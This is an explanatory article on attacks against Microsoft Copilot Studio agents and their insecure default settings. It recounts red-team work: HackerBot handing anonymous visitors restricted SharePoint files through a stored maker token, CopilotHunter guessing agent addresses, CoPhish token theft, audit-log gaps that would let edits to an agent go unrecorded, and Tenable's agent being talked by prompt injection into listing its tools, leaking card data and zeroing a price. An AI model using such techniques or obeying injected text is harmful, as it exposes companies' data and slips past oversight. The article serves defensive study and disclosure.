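# Attacks on Microsoft Copilot Studio agents and their insecure default settings

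## What Copilot Studio is and the fifteen problems described in 2024

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product that employees use to build chatbots and autonomous agents without writing code. The employee describes in ordinary language what the bot should do, connects it to company documents or databases, and publishes it in a chat program or on a website. The product developed from an older chatbot builder, Power Virtual Agents, and is part of the Power Platform, Microsoft's family of tools for building business software with little or no programming. Microsoft called these bots copilots in 2024 and now calls them agents. The employee who builds an agent is called its maker. The agent exists in the organisation's tenant, a separate space in Microsoft's cloud with its own users and data.

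Microsoft released Copilot Studio in late 2023. Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a July 30, 2024 earnings call that 50,000 organisations had used it, 70% more than a quarter earlier. Eight days later, Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, told the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that an agent built with Copilot Studio could go wrong in fifteen ways, several of them caused by its default settings.

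### Two products called Copilot

Microsoft sells a separate product with a similar name, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a ready-made assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and the other office programs. Employees ask it questions, and it searches their emails, chats and documents. Microsoft limits its access to what the signed-in user can already open, so a clerk who cannot open the payroll folder cannot get payroll data by asking Copilot.

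The maker of a Copilot Studio agent chooses who may talk to it. For many of the agent's connections to company systems, the maker also chooses whether it uses the permissions of the person asking or the maker's own. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, also distinguishes the agent from the assistant by ownership, since the assistant serves one person while the agent belongs to the organisation and stays in place when employees leave or change jobs.

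Journalists have confused Copilot Studio with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) describes both of Bargury's talks that week as demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot. But the slides for the first, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, are entirely about Copilot Studio. Only the second, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, dealt with the ready-made assistant.

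### How a maker builds an agent

Bargury explains the product through two invented employees of a large company. Jill works in finance, answers the same questions from colleagues all day, and has heard that a copilot could answer them for her. Jack, the new head of security, is on his first day and has a checklist. The slides, which Black Hat published, show Jill moving from screen to screen and list a risk for nearly every choice she makes.

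Jill begins with knowledge sources, the places an agent reads to answer questions. She can give it a public website, but somebody else controls the content, which may be false or out of date. She can upload files, but the agent then has each entire file, including hidden metadata, and any colleague she makes a co-owner can download the originals. A link to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company documents, brings in every page beneath that link, including pages that colleagues add later. She can also use tables in Dataverse, the Power Platform's database, but other applications may use the same tables, which may keep gaining records she never considered.

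Part of this has since improved. Microsoft now says in its documentation that answers from SharePoint and Dataverse knowledge contain only what the person asking is allowed to see. Uploaded files have no such check, so anyone who can chat with the agent can get answers from them.

A topic is a scripted conversation or task that the agent runs when a user's words match it. In an example from Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, a customer types "When do you open?" and the agent matches the question to a topic called Store hours, whose script asks which shop the customer means and then gives the times. A new agent in 2024 could come with sixteen topics, which Bargury reports most makers leave unchanged. If a maker adds a topic whose name resembles an existing one, a user's wording can trigger the wrong script. According to the slides, similar names also "volunteer information to attackers",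 presumably because an agent that offers a choice between topics reveals what it can do.

Jill then finds a switch for what Microsoft now calls generative orchestration. When it is off, the agent compares the user's message with trigger phrases and runs the closest topic. When it is on, a language model reads the message, chooses which topics and tools to use, puts them in order and fills in their inputs. If a user asks about the weather in Seattle, the model takes "Seattle" from the question and passes it to the weather tool. Microsoft's *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)* explained at the time that the model chooses mainly by the descriptions the maker has written for each topic and tool. A vague, duplicated or malicious description can therefore lead it to choose the wrong one.

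In 2024 generative orchestration was an unfinished feature that Microsoft did not recommend for live use, and a maker had to turn it on. Jill does, and accepts a notice about her data "flowing outside your organization's compliance and geo boundaries". Microsoft's *Orchestrate agent behavior with generative AI* shows that by mid-2025 new agents used this mode unless someone changed the setting, so a risk that Bargury had tied to an optional setting now came with new agents by default. Microsoft has since added a newer engine. In the company's own evaluations, agents on this engine kept working at a problem after a tool failed in 84–91% of cases, compared with fewer than 7% on the standard engine (Microsoft, 2026).

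A tool, which Microsoft called an "action" in 2024, is an operation the agent can perform, such as sending an email or reading a record. Many tools use connectors, which are ready-made links to other services. Microsoft says there are more than 1,400 connectors, including ones for Salesforce and ServiceNow. Jill has to choose whose access each of these tools uses. If she picks the option that was called "Copilot author authentication" in 2024, everyone who talks to the agent uses the tool through her account.

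The tool's other settings have default values, so Jill doesn't have to choose them. The setting that makes the agent ask the user before it does something destructive is off by default. The agent also chooses which data table to open, and in which environment (a compartment of the tenant that holds its own apps and data), based on what the user types. If it chooses wrong, it opens data outside the agent's purpose, and a malicious user can make this happen by naming another table. If someone has typed a password into a connection or an automated workflow, the model may read it and repeat it in an answer.

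Microsoft now advises makers to keep payments and deletions in fixed scripts or require confirmation before they run. This advice is sound, but it only helps if makers read it.

Last, she decides who gets in. Microsoft offers three kinds of authentication:

- **No authentication:** anyone who has the link can chat with the agent, and the maker cannot restrict who does.
- **Authenticate with Microsoft:** users sign in with their company account, and the agent runs mainly in Teams and Microsoft 365.
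- **Authenticate manually:** users sign in through a service that the maker sets up, and the agent can appear elsewhere too.

The manual option has a separate switch that requires users to sign in. When the switch is off, the agent asks for a login only when the conversation reaches a topic that needs one. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a talk outline on pretalx, lists this among the insecure defaults: a bot "can require authentication but not enforce it".

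The choice of authentication determines which channels an agent can be published to, such as Teams, a website or Facebook. By August 2024 new agents started with Teams only. This had not always been the default, and Bargury complained that the interface practically encouraged makers to change it. Jill also shares the agent with colleagues. On the sharing screen she can make them co-owners as well as users, and she can include guests, who are people from outside the company with an account in its tenant.

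### Prompt injection

A language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's message and any documents it has looked up as one run of text. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to read. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the maker's.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent. A user of Jill's agent might tell it to set aside its task and read from another table. In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack, the attacker hides the instructions in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker never has to talk to the agent, because when an employee asks an innocent question, the agent fetches the document and follows the hidden instructions,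 using whatever access it has.

Conventional software partly addresses this sort of problem by carrying commands and content separately. Inbar Raz, Zenity's vice president of research, recommends the same for agents in the pretalx outline, along with giving the model less power and keeping users' sessions apart. Separating commands from content is hard in Copilot Studio because generative orchestration works by letting a model turn text into operations.

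### The promise and the people who tested it

A product is secure by default if its starting settings are safe for someone who changes nothing. The abstract of Bargury's talk, preserved in Thinkst's *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), describes the promise of Copilot Studio as letting everyone build a secure copilot because every bot starts out secure. Microsoft (2025) later named "Secure by Default" as one of its core security principles and committed the product to it. The terms in the Microsoft overview make the maker "solely responsible" for the agent's design, development and implementation. Such disclaimers are common in software, but this one makes the defaults very important, because a finance employee who accepts them has not knowingly made a security decision.

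Bargury worked in the office of the chief technology officer for Azure security at Microsoft before co-founding the security company Zenity, where he became chief technology officer. He gave *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* at Black Hat USA on August 7, 2024. Avishai Efrat, a senior security researcher at Zenity, recorded the demonstration of how to search the internet for open agents, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024). The team released the scanning tool, CopilotHunter, on the day of the talk. Raz presented the material at the Hack.lu conference on October 24, according to hack.lu's *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2024). Raz and Bargury also presented it together at Ekoparty that year, in a 48-minute talk listed in Class Central's *15 Ways to Break Microsoft Copilot Studio*.

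Zenity sells protection for these agents. Its webinar notice, *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, describes the company as the first to offer comprehensive security support for the product. TechIntelPro's *Zenity Enhances Copilot Studio with Secure AI Agent Integration* (2025) reports that a closer collaboration with Microsoft led to controls that run inside Copilot Studio agents, which Zenity announced in September 2025. Zenity therefore gains when customers worry about the defaults, but also has reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft. These interests matter more for claims about how many real agents were exposed and what they leaked than for descriptions of the settings, which any customer could check.

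### The fifteen problems

The table keeps the numbers from Bargury's recap but groups the problems by the question each one relates to. The slides link the result for each of the first eleven to a particular part of the product. The last four follow from the publishing and sharing screens.

| Question | No. | Problem | Setting or part that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the agent | 12 | Over-sharing access through channels | Publishing beyond Teams, for example on a website or Facebook |
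| | 13 | Unauthenticated chat | The "No authentication" option |
| | 14 | Over-sharing ownership with members | Making colleagues co-owners |
| | 15 | Over-sharing ownership, and more, with guests | Sharing that includes outsiders with accounts in the tenant |
| What it can reach | 2 | Multiple data leakage scenarios | Uploaded files |
| | 3 | Over-sharing sensitive data | SharePoint links and Dataverse tables, with all present and future content |
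| | 6 | Data leaving the organisation's compliance and geographic boundaries | Consent given when turning on generative orchestration |
| | 7 | Sensitive data over-sharing and leakage | Tools that run with maker credentials |
| | 11 | Hardcoded credentials in an answer | Passwords typed into connections or workflows |
| What can steer it | 1 | Unreliable and untrusted input | Public websites as knowledge sources |
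| | 4 | Unexpected execution path | Similarly named topics; poor tool descriptions |
| | 5 | Unexpected execution path and operations | Generative orchestration combined with tools |
| | 8 | Destructive, unpredictable actions | User confirmation left off |
| | 9 | Out-of-scope access | The model's wrong guess at an environment or table |
| | 10 | Unintended data access | A user's deliberate injection of another environment or table |

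Few of these problems are bugs, in the sense of a program doing something its developers did not intend. Some are defaults, such as the confirmation box starting unticked (8) and the model picking the table from the user's words (9 and 10). Others are mistakes that the tool makes easy, such as uploading a file without checking its contents (2) or leaving a password in a workflow (11). Still others are limits of the design. A model that chooses its own steps will sometimes choose badly (5), and no setting gives Jill control over another organisation's website (1).

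Bargury told Dark Reading that Microsoft had fixed the issues and given administrators new controls, including a way to stop employees from creating publicly shared bots. The claim that the issues were fixed makes most sense for the early default settings, which Bargury called "way overpermissioned". A company can change a default in one release and block some mistakes by rule, but a patch cannot remove a language model's tendency to treat the text it reads as possible instructions.

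The fifteen problems have only about eleven distinct causes, because several overlap. Problems 9 and 10 come from the same setting, in one case by accident and in the other on purpose. Problem 3 covers shared maker access under SharePoint, and problem 7 covers it again under connectors. Problem 5 repeats problem 4 with "operations" added, and problems 14 and 15 differ only in whom the maker invites.

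How the problems combine matters more than how many there are. Bargury's slides call these combinations vulnerability chains. For example, when a maker combines unauthenticated chat (13) with maker credentials (7), an anonymous visitor can use the maker's access. Either setting alone may expose little. A public agent that has access only to the office opening hours has little to leak, and an agent that uses Jill's access but that only Jill can open shows her nothing she could not already see.

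## How agents became open to the public

In December 2023, Copilot Studio's default authentication setting let anyone with an agent's link use it. Bargury relied on this default that month for HackerBot, a demonstration agent that gave anonymous visitors restricted company files. By August 2024, Microsoft had changed the default so that new agents required a company login and ran only in Teams.

It is unclear exactly when Microsoft made the change. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*, an account of the company's scanning research, places it after Bargury's Black Hat talk. But the slides Black Hat published for that talk already list Teams as the default, so Microsoft must have acted earlier. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* reports that Microsoft made the change after Zenity raised the problem.

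The new default was easy to undo, and makers had a reason to do so. A maker who wants the agent on a website or on Facebook can't keep the Teams login. The manual option requires technical details from a login service, which someone in finance is unlikely to have, while "No authentication" requires none. This is probably why Bargury complained that the interface encouraged the change.

The change also did not affect existing agents, which kept their settings because a default applies only when someone creates an agent. To secure an agent that had no login, its maker had to turn the login on and publish the agent again, since authentication changes take effect only on publication. Microsoft notes that "classic" chatbots, the older type, still start without a login.

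### Sharing with colleagues and guests

Even an agent that requires a company login may be open to tens of thousands of people at a large company, some of whom work elsewhere. In August 2024 an administrator described this problem in a personal blog post, *Copilot Studio Chatbots want EVERYONE to talk to them*. The administrator had accidentally broken several internal chatbots while tightening security in an employer's tenant, and found while repairing them that makers could by default share an agent with everyone in the tenant, including guests. Makers could also choose "No authentication".

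Guests are often contractors or suppliers. Zenity estimated in 2024 that the average large enterprise had 6,200 guests with privileged access to copilots and other low-code applications. According to Zenity Labs, Bargury had shown at Black Hat a year earlier that a guest could copy whole company databases through connections that employees had shared with the entire organisation.

Administrators could already restrict both settings in August 2024. A tenant-wide switch, which the blogger credits to Bargury's research, turned off sharing with everyone, and a data policy could block agents that didn't require a login. But the blogger warned that both measures applied only to agents deployed afterwards, so someone still had to find and correct the older ones.

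### How CopilotHunter found agents

An open agent is a smaller risk if nobody outside the company knows its address. Zenity built CopilotHunter to test whether outsiders could work out these addresses, and found that they could.

Copilot Studio gives each agent a demo website, where people can try it. As Zenity Labs explains, the address of that website has three parts that matter:

- **The environment.** Every tenant has a default environment, which many makers use, and its identifier contains the tenant's ID. Anyone who knows a company's web domain can look up that ID through a public Microsoft service.
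- **A short prefix.** Makers usually keep the one the platform generates, in which only three characters vary. If these are digits and lower-case letters, there are 46,656 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly.
- **The agent's name.** Makers tend to choose the same sorts of words, so a list of common names finds many agents.

None of these parts is secret, and each is harmless alone. CopilotHunter combined them into candidate addresses and sent a request to each. Microsoft's service responded differently depending on whether the address had no agent, an agent that required a login, or an agent open to anyone. The tool needed no password or account. Zenity later offered companies a scan of their own domains through a web form titled *Assess your risk from AI apps, copilots, agents, and bots*.

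An agent that can be found may not respond to strangers, and one that responds may hold no confidential information. Bargury described these steps separately to Dark Reading. He located agents, tested which would respond to him and what they could do, and then took information from them. The evidence is weaker for each successive step. The slides list "basic bot interaction" among CopilotHunter's functions at release and "advanced bot interaction" among its planned functions, whereas Zenity (2024) described the tool in its conference recap as using generative AI to extract sensitive company data.

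At least some public agents leaked data. Zenity Labs shows a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company that its researchers found in one. The researchers say they contacted affected companies where they could, but often could not tell who was responsible for an agent. They don't say how many agents leaked confidential information.

Some of the agents were public on purpose. Zenity's recap gives the example of one that helps customers navigate a website, and Zenity Labs accepts that public access alone is not evidence of a vulnerability.

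### How many agents were exposed

Three numbers from 2024 appear again and again in accounts of this research, and journalists have often misreported them.

Zenity Labs reports finding "tens of thousands of existing bots" on the internet by guessing addresses, and separately mentions "thousands of explorable public Copilot Studio bots". Bargury told Dark Reading that the tens of thousands were open agents, but that he then had to find out which of them he could talk to. The larger number therefore probably includes agents that asked for a login, so thousands is the safer figure for agents that a stranger could use.

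The other two numbers describe the average large company, which supposedly had about 3,000 agents, 63% of them exposed. Reports differ on what "exposed" means. PC Gamer wrote that 63% were discoverable online and concluded that a typical Fortune 500 company had about 2,000 agents ready to give out confidential information. The Daily Telegraph (2024) wrote that the public could operate 63% of private business chatbots. Gestalt IT presented the average per company as a total, reporting that Zenity had found over 3,000 internal bots online.

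Zenity published the figures in *The State of Enterprise Copilots & Low-Code Development in 2024* (2024) on September 10, a month after the Black Hat talk. According to the press release, reprinted in CIO Influence's *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security Vulnerabilities*, large organisations had an average of more than 2,600 active copilots each, and 63% of these "were overshared to members of both the enterprise and the public". That could mean that all of the overshared agents were open to the public, or that some were open to the public and others to too many colleagues. The press release doesn't define "overshared" or give the number of organisations.

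The 63% figure comes from what Zenity describes as a year of data gathered from many of the world's largest organisations, not from an internet scan. Zenity says these organisations used an average of seven different copilot and low-code platforms, and the press release lists Salesforce, ServiceNow, Zapier and OpenAI as well as Microsoft. So the figure isn't specific to Copilot Studio, and the organisations were not a random sample.

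If 63% of 2,600 agents were open to the public, each company would have had about 1,600 of them, and the Fortune 500 alone would have had about 800,000. Zenity's scan of the internet found tens of thousands, at most an eighth as many, even counting those that may have required a login. Agents on other vendors' platforms and Copilot Studio agents with hard-to-guess addresses must account for part of the gap, but it is so large that most of the 63% were probably open to too many people inside the company, and only a minority to the internet.

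### Microsoft's reply

In a statement that PC Gamer reproduced, Microsoft thanked Bargury for responsibly reporting the techniques in his conference research and said it was investigating. It compared them to other "post-compromise" techniques, which attackers use once they are inside a system, and said his techniques "require prior compromise of a system or social engineering".

This fits some of what Bargury showed that week. In one demonstration he sent a harmless-looking email containing instructions for the assistant, and in another the assistant showed its user a fake Microsoft login page. Both involved deceiving someone, or at least getting a message into an employee's mailbox.

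Microsoft's statement does not fit an agent that needs no login. An attacker who finds the agent's address can open the page and start typing, without stealing an account or tricking an employee, because the maker has already given them access. Microsoft may have been responding to Bargury's second talk, about the ready-made assistant, but as a reply to his first talk the statement misses the main point.

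### The settings now

Microsoft now describes agents as secure by default, but acknowledges that makers may change the settings without knowing the risk. A new agent requires a Microsoft login and is shared with no one until its maker chooses whom to share it with. According to Microsoft's *Data loss prevention example*, as it stood in September 2024, agents with this login worked only in Teams. They now also work in SharePoint, Power Apps and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so makers have less reason to switch the login off for colleagues who don't use Teams.

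Copilot Studio also scans each agent before publication and warns the maker if the agent requires no authentication, uses the maker's credentials, or is shared with the whole organisation. The maker can publish the agent despite these warnings.

To prevent this, an administrator needs a data policy that blocks the connector called "Chat without Microsoft Entra ID authentication in Copilot Studio" (Entra ID is Microsoft's login system). Makers can then no longer choose "No authentication", and users have to sign in. The policy can also block connectors for individual channels, such as Facebook or WhatsApp. The one for "Direct Line channels" covers custom websites and the demo website, which CopilotHunter searched for.

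Zenity Labs recommended these same blocks in August 2024. It also warned that data policies were an easily bypassed governance tool and should not be considered a security mechanism. Microsoft has since dealt with one weakness, which was that administrators had to use a scripting tool to opt in to enforcement for Copilot Studio before 2025, as Microsoft acknowledged when it dropped the requirement. Policies have applied in every tenant since early 2025, and they now cover agents that were once exempt.

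But someone still has to create the policy. Some organisations may have the block without choosing it, because Microsoft puts newer connectors in a default group that many companies block automatically. Others believe they require a login when they don't. A Microsoft support article describes a configuration in which users could still publish agents without authentication despite attempts to enforce it, and recommends blocking the connector for the whole tenant.

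A newer Microsoft feature, now in preview, deals better with old agents. It lets administrators decide which kinds of authentication an environment allows. If an agent is already public and breaks the new rule, it stops responding until someone corrects it. That would shut off the agents left over from 2023 without anyone having to find their makers. Microsoft does not yet recommend the feature for production use.

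An agent that requires a login may still be open to outsiders. Under the manual option, a maker can use a general login service such as Google or Facebook, which lets anyone who signs in chat with the agent. The maker cannot then limit the agent to particular employees. The two strictest settings of the preview feature prevent this by accepting only Microsoft's own login system.

### Exposure that Microsoft still sees

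In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers listed ten mistakes they had repeatedly seen organisations make when setting up agents. Sharing an agent with the whole organisation came first, and agents without authentication came second. The list shows that the problem persisted after the default changed, but it includes no figures for judging whether exposure has fallen since 2024.

The researchers illustrate the list with a help-desk agent. Its maker, from the support team, connects it to a company database so that it can look up customer information, then decides that it needs no login because it is "only" for internal use. Microsoft adds that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates an agent like this. The warnings before publication go to the maker, who in this example has already accepted the risk.

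The post recommends limits on sharing, including a maximum number of recipients, for agents that are shared too widely, and data policies for agents without a login. It states that authentication is "on by default", yet gives "left in its default state" as one reason why an agent has none.

Both statements can be true if the second is about agents from before the change, or about classic chatbots. It may also be about the manual option with its sign-in switch off, since the post also counts agents that prompt for a login only on demand as exposed. The mismatch could also come from careless editing. Another version of the post from Microsoft has the phrase about the default state but not the words "on by default", and it gives its recommendations in a checklist at the end instead of after each mistake. This suggests that someone revised the post and left the old explanation in place.

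### Changes that left no record

Zenity Labs had also advised administrators in 2024 to watch the audit logs. In late August 2025, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring software company, found that this would not have worked. They created an agent, changed its settings, waited a day and searched Microsoft's log. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), the log did not show when an agent was shared or published, or when its authentication or conversation recording settings were changed.

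An attacker who could edit an agent could therefore have removed its login, turned off conversation recording and published the altered agent without leaving the expected records. The attacker could then have questioned the agent anonymously from outside. Microsoft's audit log would not have recorded the conversation either, because it records chats only when the user has signed in. Datadog reports no case of this happening. The attack requires an account with editing rights, so Microsoft's phrase about prior compromise does apply here.

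Microsoft rated the problem "Important" and fixed it by October 5, 2025. Datadog confirmed that all four changes now appeared in the log. In November two of them were missing again, at least some of the time. These were changes to authentication and to the recording of conversations, the two that an attacker would most want to hide. Microsoft worked on another fix over the winter, but said on March 2, 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog published its findings eight days later and reported that the records were still unreliable.

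### When the attacker builds the agent

Datadog Security Labs came across the logging problem while studying a different attack, in which the attacker owns the public agent. Its *CoPhish* (2025) describes how an attacker can build an agent in their own tenant, publish its demo website and send the link to a victim. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft domain, and the page looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot.

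The victim clicks "Login" and sees a request to give an application access to their account. If they agree, the agent receives a token that grants whatever access the victim approved, which may include reading and sending email. The agent forwards the token to the attacker from Microsoft's servers, so nothing unusual appears in the victim's network traffic.

The defence is to restrict which applications employees can approve. Blocking unauthenticated chat in the victim's company doesn't help, because the agent is in somebody else's tenant. Microsoft tightened its default rules on approvals in July 2025 and announced further limits for late October. Those rules do not cover administrators who can approve applications, and an attacker with no access to the company can still target those administrators.

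## What an agent can reach through its maker, connectors and files

Bargury built the agent HackerBot to show how much a public agent could expose. In December 2023, anyone who opened its web page could list and download the files on a SharePoint site called "HR Compliance", which had the sensitivity label "High Restricted". The agent required no login, and users didn't have to trick it because it was scripted to hand over the files.

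### How HackerBot got past Microsoft's block

Microsoft stated in its documentation that an agent could not retrieve information from SharePoint unless users had to log in. This was true of knowledge sources. If a maker gave a new agent a SharePoint address to read, Copilot Studio published the agent but suspended it until the maker required a login.

Microsoft had blocked one route to the SharePoint site, but Bargury reached it through a topic. When a visitor's message contained a trigger word such as "confidential", the topic started and used a SharePoint connector to list the site's files. An automated workflow then fetched the file the visitor wanted and returned its contents as encoded text that the visitor could decode.

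SharePoint still required permission for each request, and every visitor's request used Bargury's. He had to sign in to SharePoint to build and test the topic. Microsoft stored the resulting login token, which lets a program renew its access without asking for the password again, and reused it for every visitor, so their requests appeared to come from an authorised employee.

A stranger using HackerBot could open only what its maker, Bargury, could open, and only in Bargury's own tenant. That limit helps less when the maker works in personnel or finance and is likely to have access to sensitive files. Building such an agent required no special rights, because Microsoft granted the licence automatically and the necessary permission by default.

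No real maker would write a topic for stealing files, but a maker who wanted an agent to fetch personnel forms for colleagues would use the same connector, workflow and stored login.

### Whose access a tool uses

Professional developers usually give a program its own account with narrow permissions. A finance employee can't create such an account, so the Power Platform lets the program use the employee's access. Users of the agent never see the employee's password or token, but they can use it to do anything the tool allows.

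Zenity Labs wrote in August 2024 that maker credentials had been the default "for many months" and were still popular. By February 2025 the default for connectors had changed, and agents asked each user to sign in to the connected service unless the maker chose otherwise, according to Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio*. Microsoft now describes end-user credentials as the default for both connectors and automated workflows.

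In its February 2026 post on common mistakes, Microsoft also describes end-user credentials as the default for tools, but a paragraph earlier it says that makers may use their own credentials because this is "the default setting of certain tools". Both statements can be right, because current documentation contains at least one exception to the end-user default.

Computer use is a preview tool that operates a Windows computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Microsoft lists maker-provided credentials as its default and warns that anyone using a shared agent with this setting can act with the author's access on that machine. Unless the maker restricts it, the tool can work in any website or application there. The security company Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio does not run computer use in agents without authentication, so the people who could misuse it are colleagues and guests,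 not anonymous visitors.

An event trigger starts an agent when something happens, such as a new file arriving in OneDrive, often with no person present to sign in. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and every tool that requires a login must also use them if the agent is to run on its own. If people can also chat with the agent, they may be able to reach data through the maker's account. Copilot Studio reminds makers of this before they publish the agent.

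The choice of channel can also lead makers to use their own credentials. Microsoft lists the demo website and mobile apps among the channels where users cannot sign in for individual tools, so a maker who wants to offer a tool there has to supply the credentials. Microsoft recommends doing this only when the risk is low, as with a tool that looks up a support team's phone number by postal code.

Administrators can now forbid maker credentials throughout an environment. Unlike the 2024 sharing limits, this control also applies to existing agents. Microsoft says that within about a minute, all their tools require the user's own login. However, both maker and user credentials are allowed by default, and forbidding maker credentials stops agents that run on triggers or schedules. A company that relies on those agents would have to keep them in a separate environment.

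The control was also delayed. A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio, an IT services company, gave October 30, 2025 as the general release date, but a later notice on itelio's site gave August 25, 2026.

### Files, sites and passwords

An agent can expose too much even when it doesn't use its maker's credentials. Suppose Jill uploads a workbook so the agent can answer questions about travel allowances, and the workbook's second sheet lists salaries. The agent can answer from both sheets. Bargury warned in his Black Hat slides that if her department keeps salaries from the rest of the company, sharing the agent more widely breaks that separation.

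Co-owners can download the workbook itself. In May 2025 Microsoft added a consent step for makers who share an agent with another maker. This may prevent some accidents, but a co-owner Jill accepts still gets the files.

After Jill has checked the SharePoint site she linked, a colleague may save a redundancy plan there. Microsoft's newer permission check should keep the plan from employees who can't open it, but the check relies on the site's permissions, which may be too broad. If the agent reads the same site through a tool with maker credentials, as HackerBot did, access depends on the maker's permissions.

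The "High Restricted" label did not stop HackerBot either. A sensitivity label protects a document only if the company has attached a rule to the label, such as encryption or an access restriction, and the software applies that rule. In May 2025, Microsoft previewed features that show labels in Copilot Studio and carry the labels on Dataverse data over to an agent's actions and answers.

Microsoft warns in the February 2026 post that makers often paste a password or access key into a topic while testing and forget to remove it. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can then copy it, and the model may repeat it in an answer. Microsoft recommends keeping such secrets in its storage service, Azure Key Vault, so that the agent retrieves them only when needed.

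The computer use tool can leave a copy of a password in the conversation transcript, even when the maker has stored the password properly. Pluto Security had the tool type a test password into a web form. The screenshot showed only dots, but the model's reasoning contained the password in plain text, and Copilot Studio saved that reasoning in the transcript. People in several administrative and support roles could read every transcript in the environment.

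Data can also leave a company's control without reaching an attacker. When Jill, a finance employee, turned on generative orchestration, Microsoft asked her to accept a notice about geographic boundaries. If her company had promised customers to keep their records in one country, she could have broken that promise by accepting.

### Tenable's travel agent

An agent with a narrow, sensible job can still have too much access. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel booking agent that the security company's researchers built. They connected it to a SharePoint file of invented customers and card numbers, gave it tools to create, read and update reservations, and instructed it to behave restrictively.

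The researchers asked the agent what tools it had, and it refused to answer. They then reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and it listed every tool with a description. This direct prompt injection showed the researchers what to try next but exposed no customer data.

The researchers simply asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned all three, including each customer's card details. They had chosen a tool that reads one record at a time because they expected it to limit users to a single reservation, but the agent ran it three times.

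Even a strict limit of one record per request would not have solved the problem, because an attacker could ask for reservation 23, then 24, then 25. The agent did not check that the reservation belonged to the person asking. The same flaw has long existed on websites where customers can see other people's orders by changing a number in the address bar.

The researchers then changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0 with a message that Tenable calls a prompt injection. The agent's maker had not intended this, but it worked because the update tool could write to every field of a reservation, including the price. Customers only needed to change their dates and number of guests.

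By the researchers' own account, prompt injection did not cause the card leak and only partly explains the free trip, although the article's subtitle attributes both to "simple prompt injection". This affects what a company should fix. A filter that looks for injected instructions has little to detect in a plain request for three reservations, and stricter wording in the agent's instructions would still depend on the model following them.

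A safer design would take the customer's identity from the login, look up only that customer's reservations, and accept changes only to dates and guests. Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if the company has to split its data into separate stores. End-user credentials would not be enough, because travel customers don't normally have accounts in the company's SharePoint, and an employee with access to the whole file could still read every reservation in it.

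The test used dummy data and an agent built for the purpose, and Tenable sells a product for securing AI systems. The test doesn't measure how many companies have made these mistakes, but it shows that someone who thought about limiting access could still choose the wrong limit.

### What data policies can block

When Bargury warned about shared credentials, Microsoft usually recommended data policies. A company worried that employees would overshare access to a database could block the database connector. Bargury replied that this was governance, which keeps well-meaning employees within the rules but would not stop an attacker.

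In 2023 research on guest accounts, a data policy stopped a guest from using an employee's shared database connection through an app, but the guest got in by using the connection directly. The policy applied to apps and automated workflows but not to the stored connections they used. Microsoft then prevented employees from creating new connections to blocked services and closed the case as fixed that November, but existing connections still worked.

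Microsoft later closed that gap too. Zenity Labs' *The Long and Winding Road of DLP Patches in Power Platform* (2024) reports that blocking a connector immediately stopped its existing connections from working. The best-documented example for Bargury's claim that data policies are "very easy to bypass" therefore no longer works.

His broader objection still holds. A data policy mainly controls which services agents may use, and doesn't account for whose access they use or who is asking. Few companies that keep their documents in SharePoint will block its connector. Once they allow it, the policy applies much the same rules to a harmless tool, such as one that reads the canteen menu, as to the one in HackerBot.

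Data policies are still worth having. Microsoft warns in *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* that every connector is available to every maker by default. It says administrators can use these policies to block individual connectors, whole types of knowledge source, event triggers and direct web requests. They can also restrict SharePoint knowledge sources to approved sites and sort connectors into groups that cannot exchange data, for example to keep a customer database apart from a social network.

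The block on direct web requests prevents them from being used to get around the other blocks. In the third scenario of its February 2026 post, Microsoft describes makers who copy a sample web request or use one for convenience instead of the ready-made connector. The request may lack encryption, and it bypasses the connector's built-in identity checks and other controls. Microsoft suggests allowing such requests only in development environments and restricting them in production.

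Sources disagree about whether a new policy stops agents that are already running. Microsoft says agents that violate the policy will fail when their makers publish them or when someone uses them. Pluto Security warns that a policy change does not automatically trigger a recheck of live agents. An administrator can test this by trying a blocked tool in a published agent.

Microsoft has since added a stricter kind of rule, called an advanced connector policy, which became generally available on June 4, 2026, according to a notice on itelio. The new policies permit only what is on an approved list, whereas the older ones let administrators list what to block. The new policies also cover individual operations as well as whole connectors, so an administrator could let Tenable's agent read reservations but not update them, though the read tool would still show one customer another's booking.

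The new policies are off until an administrator turns them on. They also don't replace the old ones, because Microsoft has ruled out extending them to the on/off switches for Copilot Studio features, including the one that blocks unauthenticated chat.

### How settings combine in one agent

Microsoft's February 2026 post describes a help-desk agent that requires no login and reads its company's customer tables through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools and data. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the post's ten risks, but doesn't say which.

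The missing login and the MCP tool are two of them, and together they suggest a third. A visitor who hasn't signed in has no company account for the tool to use, so the tool must reach the tables with stored credentials, most likely the maker's. Like a user of HackerBot, the visitor then has a support employee's access to customer records.

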